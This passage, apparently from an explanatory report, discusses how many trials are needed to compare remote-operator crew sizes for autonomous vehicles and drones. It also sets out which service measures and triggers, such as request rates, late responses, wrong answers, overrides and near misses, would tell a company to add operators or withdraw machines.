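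Comparing two crews takes even more trials. If the existing crew fails 5 percent of the time and the smaller one 10 percent, researchers need more than 400 trials with each crew to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A result of "no significant difference" from a small trial is therefore poor evidence that the smaller crew is as safe as the existing one.

Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a confusing display causes one crew in five to fail, 20 trials have a 99 percent chance of revealing it. For a problem that affects one crew in 100, the chance is 18 percent.

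Testing takes much longer when faults are rare. If sessions last four hours and one in five contains a fault, observing 20 faults takes 400 hours and observing 300 takes 6,000. As a compromise, researchers can measure noticing and fixing separately, using a limited number of long sessions to see how often operators notice a fault and many short ones to see how often they fix it once they know about it. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate for the whole task, but it will probably be too high because an operator taken by surprise may diagnose the fault less well.

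### What to record in service

No affordable trial can rule out rare failures, so a company should introduce a new arrangement gradually. Neogi and colleagues expect regulators to approve small crews for large numbers of aircraft gradually too, starting with operations where an accident would do little harm. The company should start keeping records before it cuts the crew so that it can compare results from before and after the change.

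Five measures cover most of what can go wrong. The table gives example triggers for the invented fleet described earlier, in which 25 operators oversee 1,000 machines, each request takes one minute, and an answer is useful only within 40 seconds. A real company would have to work out its own triggers.

| Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per machine-hour | Above 1.05 over a week | Add operators or reduce the fleet |
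| Requests per machine-hour | Above 1.5 for a few minutes | Take machines out of service at once |
| Slowest responses | More than 1 in 1,000 after the deadline | Find out which stage caused the delay |
| Wrong answers in a weekly review of 300 | 7 or more | Investigate |
| Wrong answers in a weekly review of 300 | 10 or more | Return the task to the earlier arrangement |
| Overrides | Rate doubles or halves | Review whether the operators were right |
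| Near misses | One that could have killed someone | Return the task to the earlier arrangement until engineers find the cause |

The operators' capacity sets the limits on requests. At 1.05 requests per machine-hour, the operators reach the 70 percent limit on busy time, and at 1.5 they have no spare time. If the rate settled at 1.2, the company would need 29 operators, or it could keep 25 and reduce the fleet to 875 machines. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for robotaxis, because Waymo has not published its request rate.

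Unanswered requests count as late responses. Each record should show how long the request waited in the queue and how long the operator took to deal with it.

Reviewers should check a random sample of answers, including those that caused no complaint, and some cases that the machine handled without asking for help. The triggers in the table assume that the safety calculation allowed for 1 percent of answers to be wrong, or three in every 300. At that rate, chance alone would produce seven or more wrong answers in about 3 percent of weeks, causing one or two false alarms a year. Ten or more would occur by chance in about one week in 900. If the true error rate doubled to 2 percent, the trigger of seven would detect it in about 40 percent of weeks, so the company would usually know within a month.

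A change in how often operators override the machine is harder to interpret. A rise may mean that a software update made the machine worse, or that operators lost confidence in it without good reason. A fall may mean that the machine improved, or that operators stopped checking it. Reviewers can find out which by looking at both the advice operators accepted and the advice they rejected.

A near miss is an event in which luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. It was a near miss, for example, when the Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin without hitting anyone. People often fail to report near misses when they are busy, so machines should record some of them automatically, such as emergency stops and answers that arrived just before the deadline. A fall in reports could mean that the system is safer or that people have stopped reporting.

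The company can add measures for particular hazards that STPA identified. For the drone with a broken video link, it could count how often the link fails and neither the operator nor the software acts within 20 seconds. If the designers believed their countdown made this impossible, a single case would show they were wrong.

### Choosing the right response

Adding operators or withdrawing machines will shorten a queue, but neither will help much if operators make mistakes because the camera view is poor or the question is ambiguous.

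A company can look for the cause of wrong answers by comparing busy hours with quiet ones. If wrong answers become common only when the queue is long, the company probably needs more operators or fewer machines. If they are just as common when operators have plenty of time, the problem is probably the display, the training or the division of work. The company should then return the task to the earlier arrangement while it fixes the problem.

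Managers should set the triggers for withdrawing machines or going back to a larger crew before the system enters service, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain away a bad week. The person in charge of each shift also needs the authority to withdraw machines without asking permission. Parking a tenth of the fleet for an hour costs little and is easy to reverse, so weak evidence can be enough to trigger it. Going back to a larger crew costs more, so it usually needs stronger evidence, but it is unreasonable to wait for statistical proof when that means waiting for fatal accidents.

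After a software update, a new display or a cut to the night shift, the company should repeat the relevant trials and start new counts. Otherwise, thousands of good answers from an earlier version could hide the current version's mistakes.
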